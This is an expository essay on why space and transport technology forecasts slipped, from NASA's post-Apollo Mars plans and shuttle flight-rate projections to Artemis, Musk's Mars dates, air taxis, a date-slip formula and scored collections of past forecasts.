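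Only the lander was specific to Mars. The living quarters were a space station module, the nuclear stages would also haul cargo to the Moon, and shuttles would bring up the crews and supplies. Sharing equipment made a Mars mission look cheap, but it also made the mission's date depend on everything else being ready on time. NASA's planners expected that by 1980 shuttles would fly 42 times a year to supply the space station and another 48 times for the lunar base. The ships' large parts needed an upgraded Saturn V, but in August 1968 NASA had refused to order more Saturn Vs because it lacked the money. The nuclear engine was further along, having run for 60 minutes in a ground test in 1967.

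Von Braun told the committee that NASA's budget would peak at $7 billion in 1975. At the same meeting Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, put the peak at about $9 billion in the late 1970s. NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year.

### The options Nixon turned down

The Space Task Group delivered its recommendations in September 1969 in *The Post-Apollo Space Program*, which described five programmes and rejected the fastest and the cheapest.

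| Programme | First Mars expedition | NASA's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pace (rejected) | 1981 | More than the group expected to be available |
| Option I | Mid-1980s | Rising from $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980 |
| Option II | 1986 | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| Option III | No date | $5.7 billion in 1976 |
| Low level (rejected) | None, and no crewed flights after the Apollo projects | $2–3 billion |

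Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, puts the projected cost for the decade from 1970 at $54.1 billion to $78.2 billion. Agnew and Paine both urged Nixon to choose Option II. The group also concluded that NASA had the ability to land people on Mars within 15 years, provided the work was funded.

Nixon's staff had already tried to keep Mars out of the recommendations. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, recalled in his memoirs telling Agnew, "There is no money for a Mars trip," as quoted in T. A. Heppenheimer's history *The Space Shuttle Decision*. Agnew demanded to see the president, then gave way and moved the 1981 mission to a list of technically feasible projects.

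Nixon adopted none of the options. He was trying to balance the budget during the Vietnam War and high inflation, and he told Paine that the polls showed people wanted cuts in space. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of the first landing, 53% of Americans opposed a Mars mission and 39% favoured one. Congress was also reluctant, and even Senator Clinton Anderson, who had protected the nuclear rocket for years, said it was not the time to commit to Mars. Within days of von Braun's presentation, two Mariner probes flew past Mars and photographed a cratered, barren surface, which weakened the hope of finding life there.

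The Budget Bureau, which prepared the president's budget, made the most thorough criticism. Its staff thought that uncrewed spacecraft gave better returns for the money than any crewed project could, and that each crewed flight served mainly to justify more of them. They considered a Mars mission in 1981 highly unlikely and doubted that NASA could develop a shuttle in five years. They were right about the shuttle, which took more than nine years from approval to first flight.

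Paine asked for $4.5 billion for 1971, and Nixon requested $3.4 billion. In 1970, NASA cancelled three Apollo landings and permanently closed the Saturn V production line. In March of that year, Nixon said that Americans would "eventually" go to Mars, but he gave no date, so the statement cannot be scored as a forecast.

### Why Apollo was a poor guide to later budgets

In *Lessons from the Past* (2014), the space policy historian John Logsdon argues that Apollo was an exception that NASA's planners took for the rule. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing for geopolitical reasons and went ahead although most of the public opposed the cost. Apollo then had the highest national priority. Once Americans had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, that reason was gone, and a trip to Mars would not bring it back. Nixon's statement of March 1970 made space an ordinary programme that would have to compete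 with others for money every year. Logsdon finds that most presidents since have accepted this policy.

NASA received nearly 4.4% of federal spending in 1966 and about 2% in 1969. Today it receives roughly a third of 1%. Part of that decline comes from growth in spending on pensions and health care, which Congress does not set year by year. Logsdon therefore prefers to look at the agency's share of discretionary spending outside defence, which is the money NASA competes for.

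| Period | NASA's share of non-defence discretionary spending |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 19% |
| Early 1969 | just above 8% |
| Mid-1973 | about 6% |
| 1977–2002 | 4–6% |
| 2003–2014 | 3–4% |

Most of the fall came before Nixon made any decision. His predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had refused to approve any of NASA's post-Apollo proposals, and the workforce of NASA and its contractors had shrunk from 420,000 to about 190,000. By the summer of 1969, NASA's budget had been falling for three years, but its achievements were still growing, and its planners extrapolated from the achievements. Option I would have needed a larger budget than NASA had at the height of Apollo, even after adjusting for inflation.

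### How NASA forecast the shuttle's flights

In January 1972 Nixon approved the shuttle, the only part of the 1969 plans he took up. NASA expected it to fly in 1979, and it first flew in 1981, two years late (a signed error of +2). NASA's forecast of how often the shuttle would fly was much further off.

Engineers had some evidence that spaceflight could become cheap and frequent. According to the National Space Society history, a Saturn V engine ran for a total of six and a half hours over 103 starts without an overhaul. Ground crews could prepare the X-15, a reusable rocket aeroplane, for its next flight in as little as six working days. In October 1969 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programmes, set a goal of cutting the cost of reaching orbit from $1,000 a pound to between $20 and $50.

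The X-15's overall flight rate was less encouraging than its fastest turnaround. Three aircraft made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968, about seven a year for each aircraft. NASA later planned to fly five shuttle orbiters 48 times a year, or nearly ten flights each. The shuttle was also much larger and had to survive re-entry from orbit. The X-15 was a research programme and may not have needed to fly more often, but it was the closest precedent available.

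The shuttle would cost billions in the 1970s and save money only in the 1980s. The Budget Bureau discounted future savings by 10% a year, so a dollar saved ten years later counted as 39 cents. The shuttle had to fly often to justify its cost. In August 1969 the Bureau compared it with the existing Titan III rocket and calculated a return of only 1.5% at 28 flights a year and 9% at 55. The shuttle's supporters therefore had a strong reason to forecast many flights.

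Savings on rockets alone could not justify the shuttle, because NASA was spending only about $130 million a year on them, under 3% of its budget. Robert Lindley, the NASA engineer in charge of the economic case, looked for savings in the satellites. If the shuttle could carry heavy, bulky loads and astronauts could repair satellites in orbit, manufacturers could build satellites from cheap standard parts, and the lower cost would attract more customers. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled that when colleagues objected that nobody could know such figures yet, Lindley charmed them into giving estimates anyway.

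The Budget Bureau wanted professional economists to do the analysis, so NASA hired Mathematica, a company that Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, had set up. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, considered 514 or 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, which is 43 or 52 a year. They calculated that the shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 a year. With 514 flights, they estimated benefits of $10.2 billion against development and fleet costs of $7.5 billion, discounted at 10%. They based these flight rates largely on the 1960s. American launches between 1964 and 1969, when NASA's budget was at its peak, had been equivalent to 61 shuttle flights a year, and the economists treated a somewhat smaller programme as cautious.

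GAO's *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* (1973) records that NASA raised its forecast from 581 shuttle flights to 779 in 13 months, and its estimate of the savings from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. On about a third of the 779 flights, the shuttle would serve as a laboratory, a use the earlier forecast had not included. Conventional rockets could not do this, so the comparison assumed they would also need a space station. GAO's auditors warned that the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the vehicles.

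This comparison shows the forecast alongside the actual results. The cost figures come from GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), and NASA gave the auditors the forecast of orbiter losses in 1973.

| Measure | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, 1979–1990 | 514 to 624 | 38 |
| Flights a year | 48 to 60 | 4.5 on average, 9 at most |
| Cost per flight, in 1992 dollars | $50.3 million | $358.1 million in 1991 |
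| Orbiters lost | at most 1 in the first 1,000 flights | 2 in 135 flights |

The shuttle made 135 flights in 30 years, and 14 astronauts died in two accidents. Some estimates of its cost overrun are larger than GAO's sevenfold figure. In Michigan Public's *Shuttle Legacy Grand, Though Not What Was Planned* (2011), the policy researcher Roger Pielke contrasts a promise of about $15 million a launch with a record of about $1.5 billion. The $15 million was the cost of adding one more flight, in 1970s prices. The $1.5 billion is the cost of the whole programme (nearly $200 billion, according to *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*) divided by the number of flights. GAO's comparison is fairer because both of its figures are average operating costs in the same year's dollars.

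Most of the sevenfold overrun in cost per flight came from flying less often than planned. The eight flights of 1991 cost about $2.9 billion in total, which spread over 60 flights would be $48 million each, close to the forecast. Sixty flights would have cost more in total, since each used up a new fuel tank, but NASA evidently misjudged the number of flights much more than the yearly expense.

Engineering explains part of the shortfall. After the 1986 Challenger accident, technicians took an average of about 160 days to prepare an orbiter, against a target of 98, and GAO calculated that at this pace NASA could fly only seven or eight times a year. NASA expected a backlog of cargo through the mid-1990s, according to Resources' *Space Transportation Policy*.

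That queue was a poor measure of demand. NASA had planned to charge a third to two-thirds of what existing rockets cost, as American Spacecraft's *More, Better, Cheaper* describes. It based those prices on more than 50 flights a year, but it needed the low prices to attract that many flights. The government had also intended to retire the competing rockets. After the accident, President Reagan sent commercial satellites back to conventional rockets, and by 1991 about 80% of the cargo on the shuttle's old schedule had moved to other rockets or been cancelled. The United States launched fewer than 30 rockets of all types to orbit in any year of the 1980s, so even a perfectly reliable shuttle would have struggled to find 48 loads a year. Satellites had become larger and lasted longer, so their owners needed fewer launches. Heppenheimer notes that the Air Force was already replacing its many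 small spy satellites with a few bigger ones when NASA was making its case.

### Moon tickets and space colonies

Others made forecasts that depended on cheap launches. In May 1969 Francis Clauser, an engineering professor at Caltech, predicted that within a decade the average citizen could afford a trip to the Moon. The following year Max Hunter, a Lockheed engineer, said the Hilton family would build a hotel in orbit if launch costs fell to $5 a pound.

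The airline Pan Am began taking names for Moon flights in 1964, when an Austrian journalist asked a travel agent to book one. Pan Am expected the flights to begin around 2000, but it went bankrupt in 1991. Interest surged after the first Apollo flights, and the list had more than 93,000 names by the time Pan Am closed it in 1971. Joining was free, so the list is weaker evidence of demand than the 278 deposits of $1,000 for the Aerocar.

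Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, had a more detailed plan. In a 1974 article in *Physics Today*, he proposed giant cylinders in space, built mostly from lunar material, with farmland inside and spin to imitate gravity. The first could house 10,000 people by 1988, and a pair of larger ones could hold millions by 2008. He offered these as the earliest possible dates, so, like Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, they are not strictly wrong. To pay for the colonies, he later proposed that colonists build solar power satellites and sell the electricity to Earth.

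In 1975 a NASA-sponsored summer study estimated that one such colony would cost roughly $190 billion, several times the cost of Apollo. The study's participants found no physical law that ruled it out. But the colonists could not sell any electricity until somebody had paid for the colony, and launches never became cheap enough to make building it affordable. In 1977 Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of government waste, promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy".

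### The goals of 1989 and 2004

Two later presidents set a goal beyond Earth orbit, which Nixon had declined to do. On 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, George H. W. Bush proposed finishing a space station, returning to the Moon "to stay" and then going to Mars. In 1990 he said there should be an American flag on Mars before the landing's fiftieth anniversary in July 2019.

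NASA's planners estimated the cost at around $500 billion over two to three decades, and Congress refused to fund the programme. A 1990 review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine suggested that NASA's budget should reach about $30 billion by 2000, or almost $40 billion in 2000 prices. The budget that year was $13.6 billion. The Clinton administration let the initiative die. If nobody lands on Mars before the end of 2026, the landing will be at least eight years behind its target date.

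In January 2004, a year after the Columbia accident, George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the shuttle, return astronauts to the Moon by 2020 and later send them to Mars. This time Congress provided money, and NASA began building rockets and a crew capsule under the Constellation programme. In 2009 Augustine led another review, which concluded that meaningful exploration would need up to $3 billion a year on top of NASA's budget of about $18.7 billion. President Obama cancelled Constellation in 2010 instead. The capsule survived and became part of the Artemis programme, whose dates have also slipped. The Moon landing planned for 2020 will be at least seven years late.

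### Difficulty, cost, purpose and customers

Nixon rejected the 1969 plans within months, before any of the new machines had failed, so technical difficulty cannot explain their collapse. It explains even less about why the United States stopped going to the Moon, where NASA had already landed. Technical difficulty better explains the Soviet failure to get there. All four test launches of the Soviet Union's giant Moon rocket, the N1, failed between 1969 and 1972, and the country then gave up on sending people.

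But engineers would probably have missed von Braun's dates even with full funding. The shuttle, which his plan depended on, arrived late and made only about a twentieth of the 90 flights a year that NASA's planners had in mind. In 1970 Nixon's science advisers thought that one or two dozen shuttle flights could lift the equipment for a Mars mission for much less than the $185 million price of one Saturn V. At the 1991 cost per flight, those launches would have cost between $4.3 billion and $8.6 billion, or about six to twelve Saturn Vs after adjusting for inflation. Technical difficulty therefore set back human spaceflight mainly by raising the cost of every later plan.

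Cost alone is also an incomplete explanation. The American economy is more than four times as large as it was in 1969, so the country could afford a programme on Apollo's scale more easily now. Logsdon's account of the lost political purpose best explains why the government has been unwilling to pay. It fits both the timing, since NASA's budget began to fall while Apollo was still succeeding, and the reasons given by the people who voted. His remedy is harder to assess. He thinks a president must set a goal, persuade the public and then provide money for as long as it takes. Both Bushes set goals and the money did not follow, but their failures do not count against a remedy that includes the money. Logsdon also allows that Nixon may have judged the public's wishes correctly.

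Private companies did not take over when governments lost interest because they lacked customers. Dennis Tito, the first tourist to reach orbit, went in 2001 and paid a reported $20 million. Only a few people have bought such trips since. Travel to orbit, like a four-million-dollar flying machine, is available only to the very rich.

The Space Task Group also wrote about satellites and robotic probes in the same year. It expected worldwide satellite navigation, surveys of crops and water from orbit, and television broadcast directly from space, all of which are now routine. It recommended sending probes past several outer planets while they were favourably aligned in the late 1970s. NASA launched the two Voyagers in 1977, and one of them reached Neptune in 1989. Two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976, the year NASA had set after an early postponement. General over-optimism cannot explain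 why the plans for astronauts fared worse, because the group was just as optimistic about machines.

Satellites had paying customers and military users. The probes had neither, but they were cheap enough to keep their funding without a special political purpose. The two Voyagers cost under $900 million in total through the Neptune flyby. In 1969 the Budget Bureau's staff calculated that NASA could send landers to Mars and probes to the outer planets on only $1.5 billion a year if it stopped flying people. An uncrewed spacecraft needs no food or air and does not have to come home, so it can be small, and its owner can accept a higher risk of losing it.

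Customers also eventually made the flight rate once planned for the shuttle possible. SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon rockets flew 61 times in 2022, slightly more than NASA had once hoped to fly the shuttle in a year. Only a handful of the Falcon flights carried people. More than half carried satellites for SpaceX's own internet service, so the company supplied most of the demand itself.

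## Target dates that kept moving: air taxis, Moon landings and Mars

Nixon rejected von Braun's Mars plan before anyone needed to revise its dates. When a project survives, its promoters have to announce a new target date whenever the old one becomes impossible. Successive dates show how fast the target is slipping, which a single missed date cannot, and that rate may be a better guide to the year of arrival than the latest announcement. Electric air taxis, the next American Moon landing and SpaceX's flights to Mars have all had enough target dates to test this.

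### Air taxis

An air taxi would carry paying passengers on short trips over a city. Most current designs are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, known as eVTOLs. Unlike flying cars, they do not drive on roads, and customers would pay for a seat rather than buy the aircraft.

In April 2017, Uber planned to demonstrate an air taxi in 2020 and start a service in 2023 (The Next Web, 2017). Its chief executive repeated both dates a year later (Los Angeles Times, 2018). In September 2020, Uber was still planning for 2023, though it had left its partners to build and certify the aircraft (Aviation Across America, 2020). One of those partners, the Californian company Joby, took over Uber's air taxi division in 2021.

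| Date set | Set by | First commercial passengers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Uber | 2023 |
| May 2018 | Uber | 2023 |
| September 2020 | Uber | 2023 |
| February 2021 | Joby | 2024 |
| November 2022 | Joby | 2025 |
| August 2024 | Joby, for Dubai | Late 2025 |
| June 2025 | Dubai's government, for Joby's service | 2026 |
| Earlier in 2026 | Joby, for the US | End of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Joby, for the US | 2027 |

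Joby Aviation (2021) had flown more than 1,000 tests over ten years when it announced the 2024 date, so the aircraft was well past its first demonstration. Certification took longer than planned. In November 2022 Joby's founder, JoeBen Bevirt, attributed the delay both to causes inside the company and to the FAA, which had changed its requirements and now had to write new standards, FlightGlobal reported. Joby planned to start in the Emirates instead, according to Gulf News' *Joby Aviation to start commercial air taxi flights in Dubai* (2024). The Dubai Media Office later gave 2026 as the date of the first commercial flight. Dubai now has a certified terminal for air taxis, but Joby has paused its test flights there because of the Iran conflict.

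The target has also become easier to meet. Uber promised an affordable service open to the public, whereas Joby's 2027 flights would be under an FAA pilot programme that lets companies fly before their aircraft have full certification. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, noted that Joby has given no date for the type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, which it needs for routine service. The date for a few limited flights has slipped four years, and the date for the service Uber described has slipped further. Archer, Joby's main American rival, also hopes to carry its first passengers in 2027, starting with its own chief executive.

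The British company Vertical Aerospace once expected to certify its air taxi by 2025. In late 2024 it gave 2028 as its target, and in July 2026 it moved the target to 2029, according to *U.K. Air Taxi Leader Delays Certification to 2029* (Daleo, 2026).

Electric aircraft have begun to do smaller jobs. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes American trial flights that carried medicines and disaster supplies along real routes. In July, two electric aeroplanes built by Beta Technologies relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. These planes use a runway, so they are not eVTOLs, but an eVTOL with no pilot on board flew cargo demonstrations in Louisiana in August.

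Since March 2026, two operators in the Chinese cities of Guangzhou and Hefei have sold rides in a pilotless two-seat aircraft made by EHang, according to *The flying taxi has been “five years away”* (Moran, 2026). The introductory fare was 299 yuan, about $41. The operators may take only one passenger at a time, and the aircraft must circle inside a fixed zone and land on the pad it left from, so the service does not take people from one place to another as a taxi would. EHang reached this point by having regulators approve a narrow use and then widen it. They certified the design in 2023, production in 2024 and the operators in 2025. In 2025 an EHang vice president said broader taxi services were three to five years away.

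### The next American Moon landing

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to put astronauts on the Moon within five years. NASA had been planning to do it in 2028.

| Date set | Target for the landing |
|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| February 2026 | 2028 |

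After seven years, the target date is 2028 again. A landing that year would be scored as four years late against Pence's goal but on time against the plan he replaced.

The money again fell short of the goal. For 2021 NASA asked Congress for more than $3 billion to develop a lander and got $850 million. In April 2021, two years after Pence's speech, it chose SpaceX to build the lander, and a legal challenge by its rival Blue Origin then held up the work until November. In February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test of landers in Earth orbit and moved the landing to the next mission. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that NASA was still aiming for a 2028 landing and would wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's.

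Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon, without landing, in April 2026. They were the first people to travel that far since 1972. In 2019 NASA had planned the flight for 2022, so it was four years late. It did meet the April 2026 target that NASA set in December 2024.

### Mars

In 2011 Musk said SpaceX could get people to Mars in about ten years, or "worst case 15 to 20 years". In 2016 he began giving specific years. New Space Economy (2026), a website about the space business, lists his targets, and press accounts give the more recent ones.

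| Date set | Mission | Target | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Uncrewed Red Dragon capsule | 2018 | SpaceX cancelled it in 2017 |
| 2016 | First crew lands | 2024 | Nobody has gone |
| 2017 | Uncrewed cargo ship | 2022 | Never flew |
| 2020 | Uncrewed Starship | 2024 | Never flew |
| March 2024 | Starship reaches Mars | Within five years | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | Starship leaves for Mars | End of 2026 | SpaceX turned to the Moon |

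Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX designed for Mars, is also its Moon lander. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, reported in October that Starship had reached orbit but still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete missions to either place. One of these is refuelling in space, which both trips need. The Moon and Mars dates therefore depend partly on the same rocket, so delays to both are not two independent pieces of evidence.

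Efficient launches to Mars are possible only for a few weeks every 26 months, when the planets are well placed. A ship that is a month late can be delayed by two years, so target dates for uncrewed missions mostly move two years at a time.

In April 2024 Musk told employees he expected a million people to be living on Mars in about 20 years. In February 2026 he said that a city on Mars would take more than 20 years and that SpaceX would settle the Moon first. *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* (陈, 2026) quotes Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend of Musk's, who said Musk had never before proposed a Moon colony. NASA's most optimistic estimate for the first humans on Mars is the mid-2030s, which is later than the worst case Musk gave in 2011.

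### A rule for a slipping date

Suppose a company announces that something will arrive in L years, and every year afterwards the target moves back by s years. After t years, the target lies L + s × t years from the first announcement. The thing arrives when the calendar catches up with the target:

t = L + s × t, so t = L / (1 − s)

If a company promises something in four years and the date slips by half a year each year, it arrives after 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. If the date slips by a full year each year, it stays four years away and never arrives.

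For example, Uber's target of 2023 was 6.2 years away in April 2017, measuring each target to the middle of its year. By November 2026 the target was 2027, so it had moved four years in about nine and a half years, and s was 0.42. The formula gives 6.2 / 0.58, or 10.7 years, which puts the first passengers around the start of 2028. Starting from Joby's date of November 2022 gives almost the same answer, and starting from Uber's of September 2020 gives the autumn of 2028. All three estimates are slightly later than Joby's current target.

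The rule assumes that a date slips at a steady rate, but Uber's did not. Its target stayed at 2023 from 2017 to 2020, so anyone who applied the rule in September 2020 would have found s = 0 and predicted a service in 2023, just as Uber did. The date began to move only after a new owner, which had to get an aircraft certified, took charge of it. Companies tend to revise dates when they can no longer avoid it, so an unchanged date may mean that work is on schedule or that nobody has checked.

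Target dates can also stop slipping. By December 2024, NASA's date for Artemis II had moved from 2022 to April 2026, a slip of about 0.66 years per year. If the date had kept slipping at that rate, the flight would have taken place in late 2028, two and a half years later than it did. When NASA set the April 2026 date, it had already flown the rocket and capsule without a crew and knew which problems remained, so its last estimate was better than its earlier ones. Targets can even move earlier, as they did for the Moon landing in 2019 and for Musk's first Starship flight to Mars between 2024 and 2025.

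When a target slips by close to a year per year, small differences in the target greatly change the date the rule gives. In 2016 Musk's target for a crew on Mars was 2024, and by 2026 he was talking about the early 2030s. If that means 2030, the target slipped six years in ten, and the rule gives 2036. If it means 2033, the target slipped nine years in ten, and the rule gives 2096. Applied to Vertical's one revision between late 2024 and July 2026, the rule puts certification in about 2034, five years after the company's own date, but one revision is very little evidence for a rate.

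The rule also assumes that someone will finish the work. When Joby announced its stock-market listing in 2021, Autoblog (2021) named two well-funded German companies, Volocopter and Lilium, as possible competitors. Both filed for insolvency in late 2024.

New Space Economy tests a related idea on SpaceX's finished projects. It divides the time each project took by the time SpaceX first announced, and calls the result the slip ratio. If a date slips steadily by s years per year, this ratio is 1 / (1 − s), however long the original schedule. For seven new kinds of SpaceX hardware, the median ratio was 3.1, which corresponds to a slip of about 0.68 years per year. Among finished projects, Musk's personal predictions and official company or NASA dates had nearly the same median ratio, but all the abandoned targets in the analysis were Musk's own dates for Mars.

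Two of its figures are wrong. It counts a test in April 2023 as Starship's first orbital flight, but the rocket blew up minutes after launch, and Starship flights were still ending in the Indian Ocean in May 2026. It also gives a delay of 41 months for the first Dragon cargo mission, between two dates that are 32 months apart. Correcting both errors raises the median only slightly, to about 3.2.

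The larger problem is that a constant ratio is hard to tell from a fixed delay. The seven projects were a median of 35 months late, and SpaceX had promised all of them within about three years. The Falcon 1 rocket, promised in half a year, came 21 months late. The crewed Dragon capsule, promised in almost three years, came 35 months late, far less than a ratio of 3.1 would predict. The two models give very different dates for long promises, and these short ones can't show which model is right. For Musk's 2016 date for a crew on Mars, a fixed delay of 35 months gives 2027, and a ratio of 3.1 gives 2041.

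### Counting Musk's deadlines

Grind, Ewing and colleagues reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's social media posts from 2011 to January 2026 and 19 Tesla investor calls since 2021 for *NYT Analysis*, published in the *New York Times* in June 2026. They found 602 goals with deadlines that he had set for his companies. According to NDTV, he met 19% of them on time and was late with or never met 35%. Another 33% were unclear, because the goal was too vague or nobody had published the outcome, and 13% were not yet due.

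The headline figure of 19% is the lowest of several that the same data support.

| Goals included | Share met on time |
|---|---|
| All 602 | 19% |
| Those already due | 22% |
| Those already due with a clear result | 35% |
| Those already due, if he met every unclear one | 60% |

The 19% figure is too low because it counts goals that are not yet due against Musk. The unclear goals are harder to classify. Companies are more likely to announce successes than failures, which suggests that Musk missed most of the goals with no published outcome. Others were too vague to judge as met or missed.

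Musk has said he chooses deadlines that he has a 50% chance of meeting. To have met half of the goals already due on time, he would need to have met about three-quarters of the unclear ones, which seems unlikely. The evidence is weaker than the number of goals suggests, though, because many of them concern the same few projects. More than 60 are about self-driving Teslas, and 19 are about Mars. When Musk moves one date ten times, that can count as ten misses. Counting this way is a fair way to judge his announcements, since he chose each new date knowing that the last one had failed, but it would exaggerate how often his projects fail.

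The success rate also depends on how much lateness is allowed. The Daily Beast reports that, of the roughly 150 goals that concern SpaceX, 32% were met within a year of the target and 19% were met more than a year late or not at all. Counting only those two groups, SpaceX met 63% within a year of the target. SpaceX may simply be more reliable than Musk's other companies, but allowing an extra year helps any project that runs a few months late. 陈 puts the share met by the deadline across all the companies at three in ten, a figure that may include some near misses.

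The reporters left out podcasts and interviews, which makes the search easier to repeat but excludes some of the best-known dates. For example, Musk gave the 2024 date for a crew on Mars while answering interviewers on stage at a conference.

His record has got worse over time. He met nearly three-quarters of the 13 goals he announced in 2015 but fewer than half of the 27 from 2020. FlowingData, a website about statistics and charts, points out that the number he achieves each year has hardly changed in the past five years, while the number he announces has grown. The decline may therefore have more to do with the number of promises he makes than with how well his companies perform.

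### Why promoters announce early dates

The planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar ones did, partly explains why these dates kept moving. But promoters also have reasons to announce a date they privately doubt.

The most obvious reason is money. Joby published its 2024 target on the day it announced a merger that would take it public at a value of $6.6 billion. Archer and Vertical went public the same way in the year of that announcement. None of them had an air taxi to sell, so investors could value them only by guessing when they would have one, and an early date made the companies look more valuable. Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, makes a similar argument about Musk, whose fortune depends heavily on what investors expect his companies to do. The lawyer Sky Moore, who has reviewed Tesla's filings, told the *New York Times* that the market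 trades on what Musk says.

Companies usually suffer little for missing a target date. American law protects listed companies from most lawsuits over failed forecasts if they identified them as forecasts and warned of the risks. Regulators did sue Musk in 2018 for saying that he had secured the money to take Tesla private, but that was a claim about the present, not a forecast. He and the company paid $40 million to settle. *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk's moonshots* (The Irish Times, November 2026) reported that investors were still backing his plans although his record of delivering on them had worsened.

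Early target dates can also speed up work. Jon McNeill, Tesla's president from 2015 to 2018, said that Musk set extremely demanding goals because he did not believe gradual improvements could produce a breakthrough. The effect is hard to test because nobody can observe how late Tesla's or SpaceX's products would have been with easier deadlines. SpaceX typically delivered new hardware about three years late but still became the world's busiest launch company.

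Governments have a different reason for setting early dates. In 2019 Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, argued that a faster Moon programme ran less political risk, because earlier programmes had taken so long that later presidents and Congresses cancelled them. The history of Mars plans since 1969 supports his concern about cancellation. Even an impossible date may help if it gets a programme far enough along that cancelling it becomes awkward. Artemis has survived two changes of president, while Constellation did not survive one, though other factors, including competition with China, may explain the difference.

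Even if every promoter were sincere, the public would hear too many early dates. Ten companies with the same technology will make ten different estimates, and the most optimistic will attract the most attention. Defector's *Let's Remember Some Publications That Said We Would Get To Mars* (2026) shows this in the coverage of Mars One, a Dutch project that in 2012 announced a permanent colony by 2023 and later moved the date to 2024, 2025 and 2027. Mars One had no rocket and planned to hire a company to build one. In 2015 *The Guardian* nevertheless published an explainer about its planned one-way trip in 2024, and *The Washington Post* reported on its 100 finalists. A Swiss court declared the project's commercial arm bankrupt in January 2019.

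## Scored collections of forecasts by institutions

Analysts at research institutes and government agencies have fewer reasons than company founders to announce early dates, so their old forecasts are a better test of whether informed people generally expect technology too soon. Several researchers have scored such forecasts, and the share they counted as right ranges from 14% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in which forecasts they sampled and what they counted as success. They agree more closely that forecasts about computers, sensors and communications came true more often than forecasts about vehicles, weapons and other physical machines.

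### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded in 1961. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each one separately on a five-point scale. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the prediction might still come true, a 4 that it was wrong, and a 5 that the judge wondered what the authors had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

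About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four best-rated were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and the other two were about nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

The rule was so strict that a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and one gave it a 4, for an average of 2.25, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. The 45% may therefore understate the share of innovations that most judges thought had arrived.

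Albright also sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields, including defence, aerospace, materials, health, and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than about 50%. The average field has about 11 forecasts, so changing the verdict on two of them would move its score by about 18 percentage points, which is less than the lead of computers and communication.

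Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to argue that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. Kahn and Wiener might instead have meant that each of those 90 to 95 had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%.

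Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every innovation on the main list was likelier than every one on the second list, each had more than an 83% chance.

The text doesn't require that, since "less likely" could compare the two lists as wholes. But Kahn and Wiener look overconfident on either reading. If 90 of the innovations had a 65% chance each, about 58 should have happened, but only 45 did. Strict scoring might explain a shortfall of 13, but probably not one of 45 or 50. For comparison, Muehlhauser notes that when untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions, they are usually right 70–80% of the time.

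Muehlhauser also gives reasons for caution. Many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same innovations were, so we cannot tell how many were easy guesses. The other scored collections also lack this comparison.

### What Mullins and colleagues checked

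Mullins scored a wider range of forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, and Mullins dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 date from 1964 to 2000 and include *The Year 2000*, United Nations population projections, and two NASA volumes on space technology. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and found 761 usable. They determined whether the event had happened for 435 of these, and lacked the time or information to check the rest.

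About 35% of the 435 forecasts succeeded, meaning that the event fell inside the 30% window. The success rate was highest for population forecasts, at 41%, and lowest for economic forecasts, at 18%. It was 37% for technology forecasts.

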